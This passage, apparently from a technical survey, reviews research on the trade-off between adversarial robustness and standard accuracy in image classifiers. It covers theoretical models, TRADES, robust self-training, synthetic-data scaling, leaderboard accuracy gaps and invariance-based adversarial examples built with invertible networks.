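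To test this, Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random units at each training step. On SVHN, with a lighter TRADES penalty, dropout raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% standard accuracy, so dropout removed about half of the original loss in standard accuracy.

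The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. For TRADES, dropout reduced the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images by 16 points, but 12 of those points came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. Standard accuracy remained 9 points below that of ordinary training. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Better generalization can evidently recover some of the loss, but the dropout results alone don't show that it can recover all of it.

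### Robustness can require more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a gap of about 50 points between robust accuracy on training and test images on CIFAR-10. They suggested that the dataset might be too small, and proved that too little data can cause such a gap in a simple model.

In the model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The learner has to estimate the unknown vector $\theta$. An obvious method is to average $y\,x$ over the training examples to get a weight vector $w$, then classify new inputs by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates.

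Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 5$. With one training example, each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels across the 10,000 coordinates. The score $y\langle w, x\rangle$ has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 moves each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $0.5\sum_i |w_i|$, a sum in which the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The weights have an average size of about 4, so the attack subtracts about 20,000 and almost always succeeds. With ten training examples, their average size falls to about 1.5. The attack then subtracts only 7,500, and robust accuracy rises to about 99%.

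Schmidt and colleagues proved that this difference grows with the dimension. When $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sigma$ is a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for a standard error of 1%. For a robust error of 1%, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough. If $\theta$ is itself drawn at random, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half when

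$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant $c$. A cleverer algorithm can therefore save at most a logarithmic factor.

With enough examples, a single classifier in this model is both accurate and robust. The model therefore explains why robust accuracy on new images is low, but it doesn't directly explain why robust training lowers standard accuracy.

The need for extra data also depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard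 accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. Each input has $d-1$ coordinates that are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an unknown rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

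If the rule is chosen at random, the training examples give no information about combinations they don't include. When $d = 23$, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Any learning algorithm must guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of combinations.

Prach and Lampert looked for milder signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10, since the labels of photographs don't follow a random rule. They used networks designed so that the output never moves further than the input, which means computing certificates takes little computation. At an l-2 radius of 36/255, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Training for longer on the same images helped much less.

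They also split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained separate networks for standard and certified accuracy:

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of the variance | Standard accuracy of an ordinary network | Certified accuracy of a robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
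| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |

The third row resembles the artificial example. Directions with almost no variance allow 85% standard accuracy but are useless to a robust network, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. However, removing them lowers an ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points, so most of their information is also available in the other directions. This is some evidence that giving up fragile patterns need not reduce accuracy much, although an ordinary network may also use fragile patterns within the first 512 components.

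Some methods could still need more data than anyone can collect. Prach and Lampert estimate that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least $10^{31}$ images to become robust on CIFAR-10.

More examples don't always help either. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a model in which hard examples have a distinguishing feature weaker than the perturbation radius. Adding such examples to the training set raises standard accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

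### Correctly labelled points can worsen a fit

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding altered training examples can increase standard error even when their labels are all correct and a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists.

The problem arises when many predictors fit the training data exactly and the training method must select one. Raghunathan and colleagues studied linear prediction, $y = \langle\theta, x\rangle$, with a method that selects the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. In their three-coordinate example, the true vector is $\theta = (1, 0, 1)$ and the only training point is $(0, 0, 1)$, whose correct value is 1. The shortest vector that fits this point is $(0, 0, 1)$, which is wrong only in the first coordinate.

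Now add the point $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct value is also 1. The first two coordinates of the solution must now add up to 1, and the shortest such solution splits this equally, giving $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The error in the first coordinate has halved, but the second now has an error of 0.5.

Whether this helps depends on how much each coordinate varies in the inputs. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variances $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, the average squared error is

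$$\text{before: } \lambda_1 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \tfrac{1}{4}\lambda_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\lambda_2$$

With equal variances of 1, the extra point reduces the error from 1 to 0.5. With $\lambda_2 = 10$, it raises the error from 1 to 2.75. For a general $\theta$ with positive first two coordinates, the extra point does harm exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

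Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that the harm can't occur if all directions have the same variance, or if the training points determine every coordinate. The second condition explains why more data eventually removes the problem.

A curve-fitting example shows how this might happen with small perturbations. The true function is a staircase, and most of the data lie on a few of its steps. A smooth curve fitted to a handful of points is nearly a straight line and follows the overall slope well. If we add slightly shifted copies of each point with the same values, the curve has to be flat around every training point. It then bends sharply between those points and has large errors on the steps with little data.

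Training a neural network doesn't select the shortest vector, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks directly. But a network can also fit its training data in many ways, and which one results depends on the training method. Raghunathan and colleagues used their analysis to justify a remedy called robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images to the training data.

### When robust classifiers are more complicated

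In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) proposed that robust classifiers may exist but lie outside the set we search. In the paper's first example, each coordinate of the input equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 40,000 coordinates, the sign of their sum matches the label more than 99.9% of the time. But the sum's average size is only 800, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can flip the sign by shifting the sum by 20,000.

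A linear classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands this attack but is right only 51% of the time. Using more coordinates makes it more accurate and easier to attack. Among linear classifiers that give every coordinate a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some constant $\gamma > 0$. Yet a classifier that rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding them is as accurate under attack as it is without one. The trade-off exists only for the simple classifiers.

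Rounding is easy, so Nakkiran gave a second example, similar to the one Prach and Lampert later used. A fragile coordinate reveals the label. The other coordinates also determine the label, but through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. Unlimited data wouldn't help here, because every robust classifier would be too slow to use.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some data with separated classes, a network needs a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension $d$ to be robust on new inputs. If the data lie near a surface of lower dimension, the number is exponential in that lower dimension. Fitting $N$ training examples robustly takes at most a number proportional to $Nd$. The perfect classifier of Yang and colleagues may therefore exist without any network of practical size being able to represent it.

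Training may also produce a boundary that is too simple. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports a small experiment in which three networks learned much simpler boundaries than robustness required. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the same data was much more robust.

It isn't clear that capacity limits current image networks. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that networks are hardly too simple, since they can fit even randomly labelled data. Prach and Lampert trained networks to near-perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. They also trained a single design to either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy by changing only the loss function, though no setting achieved both. They note that fitting the 50,000 training images doesn't prove that a network could fit the whole distribution.

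### How far does adversarial training move the boundary?

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary that minimizes robust error with the one that minimizes standard error, for two classes and with no limit on the classifier's complexity.

The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose that class 0 lies mostly on the left and class 1 mostly on the right, with densities $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$. The most accurate threshold is the point where the densities are equal. Under attack, a threshold $t$ fails on every member of class 0 to the right of $t-\varepsilon$ and every member of class 1 to the left of $t+\varepsilon$. The best robust threshold therefore satisfies

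$$\rho_0(t-\varepsilon) = \rho_1(t+\varepsilon)$$

If the densities are mirror images, the threshold doesn't move. If one density falls more steeply than the other, the threshold moves by less than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Morris and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of dimensions. Within a bounded region, the two boundaries are at most $C\varepsilon$ apart if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart if it may have corners. The result requires continuous densities whose difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. In the smooth case, the extra standard error within the region is of order $\varepsilon^2$, because the boundary moves across a narrow strip where the two classes are almost equally likely.

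This fits with Kumano's proof that accuracy can fall even with unlimited data, because the size of that loss may depend on the radius. Robust training can cause a loss of accuracy that more data wouldn't remove but that becomes very small as the radius shrinks.

For real images, however, the guarantee is weak because the constant $C$ typically grows with the number of dimensions. If $C$ equaled that number, the limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would be $3{,}072 \times 0.031 \approx 96$, but no two images are more than 1 apart in l-infinity distance. Morris and colleagues also proved a version for limited data, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

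### Does the impossibility theorem apply to photographs?

None of this work contradicts the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which is correct for the distribution they describe. The results on sample size and minimum-length solutions also do not rule out the same tradeoff in photographs. A network could lose some accuracy because the data make some loss unavoidable, and lose more because it has too few training examples.

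Researchers disagree about whether a loss is unavoidable for photographs. Yang and colleagues, Nakkiran, and Raghunathan and colleagues believe that a robust and accurate classifier exists for them. The last two base this on human vision, which is probably a better argument than the distances between images in a dataset, which Yang and colleagues rely on. Zhang and Sun disagree because they think the labels themselves are uncertain.

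An unavoidable loss would remain however large the training set became. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the subsets grew. They suggest that the loss would vanish with infinite data. But Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 trend ends at 50,000 training images, where a clear loss remains.

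## How much accuracy does robust training cost today?

Today's robust networks still lose some standard accuracy, whether or not the loss is avoidable in principle. Papers on robust training usually report a new network's standard and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. A reader who sees a standard accuracy of 84% can't tell whether robust training lowered it by 2 percentage points or 10. Bunzel filled in the missing figures for all 186 robust networks then on the RobustBench leaderboard.

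The table gives the average accuracy gaps, in percentage points, between robust networks and several baselines. Comparison with the best published ordinary network, whatever its design and training data, shows how far robust networks are from the state of the art. An ordinary network of the same design gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost to robust training itself. For about half of the designs, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, so Bunzel substituted a related design. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

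| Setting | Robust networks | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same or related design | Gap to same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

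These averages include networks from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy the best current methods lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have an average standard accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary network (99.5%) but only about 2 points below the typical matched baseline (96.0%). MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, loses the least, with a standard accuracy of about 95.2%. On ImageNet, the most robust network has a standard accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary one.

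The 17.5-point gap on CIFAR-100 is probably too large. Bunzel gives the most robust network on that dataset a standard accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart, which implies that the counterpart reaches 95.34%. Bunzel uses exactly that figure for the same design on CIFAR-10, while the median baseline on CIFAR-100 is 80.75%, so this looks like a mix-up between the two datasets. The 14.0-point gap is more reliable, although it is based on only ten networks.

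In the l-2 setting, nine robust networks can be compared with ordinary networks of the same design, and all nine have lower standard accuracy. The smallest gap is 0.84 points. A few other robust networks seem to lose no accuracy, but their baselines are not exact matches. The most robust of these has a robust accuracy of 87.28% and a standard accuracy of 95.51%, which is 0.17 points above that of a baseline with a smaller design. The l-2 requirement is also weaker, because a change permitted under the l-infinity limit of 8/255 can be more than three times as long as the l-2 radius.

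Matching networks by architecture doesn't control for training data. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra images, whereas the matched baselines mostly come from the papers that introduced each architecture and from standard code libraries. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original training recipes rather than later, better ones. Both choices make the accuracy lost to robust training look smaller than it is.

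### Splitting robust error in two

Much of the later work builds on TRADES, a training method by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They begin by separating the two ways in which an image can count towards robust error. Either the network mislabels the unaltered image, or it labels that image correctly but changes its answer somewhere in the ball:

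$$\mathrm{Err}_\varepsilon(f) = \underbrace{\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\big]}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{\Pr\big[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\big]}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on Bunzel's list has a natural (standard) error of 6.4% and a boundary error of about 18.3%.

Reducing one part of the robust error can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a switch. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50% rather than 100%. However, an attack on any input in this example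 can reach inputs whose correct label is different. The example shows what happens when the radius is too large for the task, which needn't be the case for photographs.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the network's output can change within the ball, and it doesn't involve the label. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, uses only the altered image and the original label. TRADES finds the altered image with PGD. It first adds a little random noise to the unaltered image, because the second term has zero gradient there.

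For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on robust error and that no tighter bound holds for every distribution. The multiclass version is a heuristic extension.

The weight $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and robustness. If it is very large, a network can do well by giving every image the same answer. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, tested with 20 steps of PGD:

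| Weight $\beta$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same sweep lowered standard accuracy by just 0.25 points.

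With a larger network, TRADES at a weight of 1 had 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for adversarial training. Raising the weight to 6 lowered standard accuracy to 84.92% and increased robust accuracy to 56.61%. A network of the same design with ordinary training had 95.29% standard accuracy.

TRADES's advantage over adversarial training has since shrunk. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained a similar network with each method and kept the best checkpoint from each run. Under AutoAttack, TRADES was 51.88% accurate and adversarial training 50.96%, but TRADES was 2.1 points less accurate on unaltered images. Adversarial training also did much better under PGD than it had in 2019, so much of the original difference probably came from how carefully each group trained its baseline.

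### Asking less of some images

Several later methods are based on the idea that robust training sets too strict a requirement for certain images. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest point where the network's prediction changes. Robustness requires a margin of only $\varepsilon$, but *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary in some of the directions that attacks use. This moves the decision boundary into regions that belong to other classes. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same effect.

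Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds examples with deliberately wrong labels. These train the network to change its prediction sooner in those directions, which keeps the margin from growing too large. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes the method as adding a term to the TRADES loss.

Wang, Ye and colleagues list the method at 59.19% standard and 23.75% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Their own ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 55.39% and 24.51%. So the helper examples seem to recover nearly 4 points of standard accuracy while lowering robust accuracy by less than 1 point, although the two results come from separate experiments.

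Wang and colleagues studied images that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can get misclassified with a perturbation about a tenth of the usual size. Shrinking or removing the training perturbations for these images hardly changed robust accuracy, while doing the same for all the other images badly reduced it. Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation radius for the fragile images.

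It also adds a consistency term. The algorithm makes two randomly modified copies of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and attacks each to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. It then penalises the network unless

$$f\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\big) \approx \lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

where $\lambda$ is a mixing proportion between 0 and 1. In other words, the output for a blend of the attacked copies should match the same blend of the outputs for the unattacked ones. The term is meant to let the network's output shift gradually with the input, as long as the final label stays the same.

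*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* concerns a different set of images, those that a network often misclassifies during training even when unaltered. Networks appear to memorize these images under adversarial training. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one that had not seen them scored about 0%.

The images a network memorizes do little for its robustness on new images. Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 19.9% standard accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, the latter worse than guessing. Training on the 10,000 easiest gave 61.6% and 39.6%. By contrast, ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy with either set (77.6% with the hardest and 78.5% with the easiest). Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but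 lowered standard accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%.

The method in that paper keeps the hard images but smooths their labels. A label normally gives the right class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this a little and divides the remainder among the other classes. The method applies more smoothing to harder images, measuring difficulty by how often the network misclassified the unaltered image during the first 90 passes through the data. Applying the average amount of smoothing to every label barely helped, so it matters which images receive more.

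The next table shows results for robust alignment and difficulty-based smoothing. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack for robust alignment and under a comparable attack for difficulty-based smoothing.

| Addition | Dataset and network | Standard accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment, to adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
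| Robust alignment, to adversarial training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
| Robust alignment, to adversarial training | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 25.02% → 25.65% |
| Difficulty-based smoothing, to adversarial training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.19% → 87.13% | 51.80% → 54.03% |
| Difficulty-based smoothing, to TRADES | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.66% → 85.36% | 54.08% → 55.19% |
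| Difficulty-based smoothing, to TRADES | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.78% → 63.32% | 28.05% → 29.68% |

Both methods improve robustness with little or no loss of standard accuracy, but the gains are small. In the setting of the first row, an older consistency method reached 83.42% standard accuracy and 47.72% robust accuracy. Robust alignment added only 0.3 and 0.2 points to these figures, about as much as results vary between training runs. Neither method brings standard accuracy close to that of an ordinary network.

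Another approach limits which parameters robust training may change. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, took a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to be robust on CIFAR-10. They found that 5% of the parameters received 68% of the total gradient. Setting those parameters to zero in the finished network cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, and standard accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%. Updating only high-gradient parameters made the network slightly more robust than updating all parameters. It also beat LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices, by about 3 points in both standard and robust accuracy. The method mainly saves memory, and the paper describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as persistent.

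### Adding unlabelled images

Extra training images have improved the trade-off far more than any of these changes to the loss. Robust self-training, which other groups introduced in 2019 and Raghunathan and colleagues analysed, gets them without any human labelling:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network robustly on both sets, with a loss that covers the unaltered images as well as the attacked ones.

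Although fragile, the ordinary network is accurate on unaltered images, so it can provide good labels for them. The robust loss then trains the new network to predict the same labels when those images are attacked.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off in noiseless linear prediction, given unlimited unlabelled inputs. In their three-coordinate example, an extra training point forced the first two coordinates of the solution to sum to 1. Choosing the shortest such solution raised the average squared error from 1 to 2.75.

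Robust self-training has to satisfy the same constraint, but it selects the solution whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs stay closest to those of the ordinary solution, which sets both coordinates to 0. With variances of 1 and 10, it therefore minimizes

$$1\cdot\theta_1^2 + 10\cdot\theta_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta_1+\theta_2 = 1$$

The answer is $\theta_1 = 10/11$ and $\theta_2 = 1/11$, close to the true values of 1 and 0, and the average squared error is only 0.09. The unlabelled inputs show that the second coordinate varies a lot, so a mistake in $\theta_2$ adds a lot to the error. In general, the theorem guarantees that the standard error is no higher than the ordinary solution's and that the robust error equals the standard error.

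Neural networks come with no such guarantee, but the results on CIFAR-10 were good. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images and tested at 8/255 with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
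| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The loss in standard accuracy from adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, in comparisons between networks trained on the same images. At small perturbation radii, robust self-training had higher standard accuracy than ordinary training without the unlabelled images.

The labels from the ordinary network are essential. A variant that used the unlabelled images only to make the network's output stable reached a standard accuracy of 83.2%, slightly below that of TRADES trained without extra images. Changes to the loss help less once a network has more data. Adding difficulty-based smoothing to robust self-training raised robust accuracy by only about half a point.

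### Synthetic images and the current record

Image generators can now supply far more training data than anyone could collect. Bartoldson and colleagues used this to measure how robustness improves with scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images by changing the generator and its settings. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

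$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ remains. With poorer images, both $B$ and $E$ are larger.

According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. Earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. The previous record in this line of work was 70.69% robust accuracy, from a network with 267 million parameters. Using the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a network of 79 million parameters, which had a standard accuracy of 93.11%.

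Their best network processed 500 million training images, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It had a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 73.71%. A smaller network trained only on synthetic images reached 93.27% and 71.7%. The best network's standard accuracy is only about 2 points below the 96.0% of a typical ordinary network on Bunzel's list. But an ordinary network might also improve with hundreds of millions of extra images, so robust training could reduce standard accuracy by more than this comparison suggests.

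The record for robust accuracy has since risen by 1.6 points to 75.28%. The top entry on Bunzel's list, which has a standard accuracy of 93.6%, uses the same network design together with MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes a network's internal features sparser after training. When Bunzel made the comparison in 2026, the leaderboard had no entries newer than 2024, so stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

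Scale alone is unlikely to raise robust accuracy much further. The fitted formula predicts that it levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network needed. Running them on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 would take roughly 3,000 years.

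Such a long extrapolation is uncertain because the ceiling depends on the constant $E$ and no network in the study came close to that ceiling, although a second formula gave a similar value. The fit is also weak evidence about whether the loss in standard accuracy would disappear, because it predicts a mix of performance on unaltered and attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the ceiling mostly to the test, since their study with human judges suggested that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

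## How can a network ignore changes that should alter its answer?

Robust training makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input, but ordinary networks can already be too insensitive. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that completely changing what an image shows can leave a network's output unchanged. In one example, several ImageNet pictures of quite different things produce exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

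### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Let $F_i(x)$ be the activations of a network's layer $i$ for an image $x$. Let $F(x)$ be its logits, the scores (one per class) that the network converts into probabilities, and let $f(x)$ be its final answer. Three sets of images share something with $x$:

$$\{x^* : F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)\} \;\subseteq\; \{x^* : F(x^*) = F(x)\} \;\subseteq\; \{x^* : f(x^*) = f(x)\}$$

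Each layer receives only the output of the previous layer, so two images with the same activations at one layer also have the same logits and the same answer. Two images with the same answer can still have different logits. With two classes, for example, the logits (5, 1) and (9, 2) both give the first class.

These sets usually contain many images, because networks discard information. A common component called a ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −3 give the same output. A CIFAR-10 classifier also has to reduce 3,072 numbers to ten logits. Much of this information loss is useful, but it is a problem when a set includes an image that the oracle puts in a different class. Jacobsen and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example, however far it is from $x$.

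A test set may not reveal that a network ignores changes that should alter its answer. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task in which the inputs are random points on two spheres with the same centre, and the label depends only on which sphere a point is on. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier for spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions that measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten of the coordinates.

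Those ten coordinates normally contribute about 2% of the squared distance, so the classifier computes a distance of about 0.99 for inner points and about 1.29 for outer points, and it labels almost all of them correctly. But an attacker can move an inner point to the outer sphere by increasing only the ten missing coordinates. The classifier still computes a distance of 0.99 and labels the point "inner".

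Trained networks behave similarly. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, earlier work on this task found networks that ignored up to 60% of the coordinates and were still almost perfectly accurate.

### A network that runs backwards

It is hard to find out what an ordinary network ignores, because the information disappears along the way. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that loses nothing. They started from the design in *i-RevNet* (2018), whose building blocks can all be undone. A typical block splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and adds a function of the first half to the second:

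$$(a,\, b) \;\to\; (a,\; b + G(a)) \qquad\qquad (a,\, b') \;\to\; (a,\; b' - G(a))$$

The second step reverses the first. If $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $G(a) = a^2$, the block outputs $(2, 9)$, and subtracting $2^2$ from 9 recovers the 5. $G$ can be a small network, and it needn't be reversible because $a$ passes through unchanged. This network shrinks the image by rearranging values into more channels, rather than discarding them as an ordinary network would.

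The i-RevNet's last step reduces everything to the logits and can't be undone. Jacobsen and colleagues removed this step to make a fully invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as it receives and uses some of them directly as logits. For a CIFAR-10 image, ten outputs would be class variables, $z_s$, and the other 3,062 would be leftover variables, $z_n$, which don't affect the answer.

Invertible networks seem to be slightly less accurate than standard ones, but they classify well enough for these results to be meaningful. On ImageNet, this network's error rate was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. ResNet-50 did clearly better, at 24.7%. *MintNet* (2019), which uses another invertible design, reports 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% for a similar ResNet.

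### Swapping the leftover variables

The attack is simple:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its class variables.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its leftover variables.
3. Combine the two and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image has the same class variables as A, so the network must give it exactly the same logits. The design doesn't determine what the new image looks like. If the class variables contained everything that makes A a cat, the new image should show a cat, perhaps with B's background, but it looks like B. Jacobsen and colleagues call such images metamers, a term from the study of perception for different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart.

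The first test used spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, which the network classified with 100% accuracy. In the plane through a point and its metamer (a different input that produces the same network output), it was possible to move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained only on the variables the network had not used for its answer, was also 100% accurate, and the same move did not fool it.

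On MNIST and ImageNet, the leftover variables determined nearly all of an image's visible content, so the researchers could combine almost any picture with any set of logits. The ImageNet metamers looked close to natural photographs, apart from occasional coloured artifacts. The researchers showed this with example images and did not measure a success rate. But the variables that the network ignored on MNIST were enough to identify the digit, since a second classifier trained on them had a test error of 0.34%, slightly below the network's own 0.39%.

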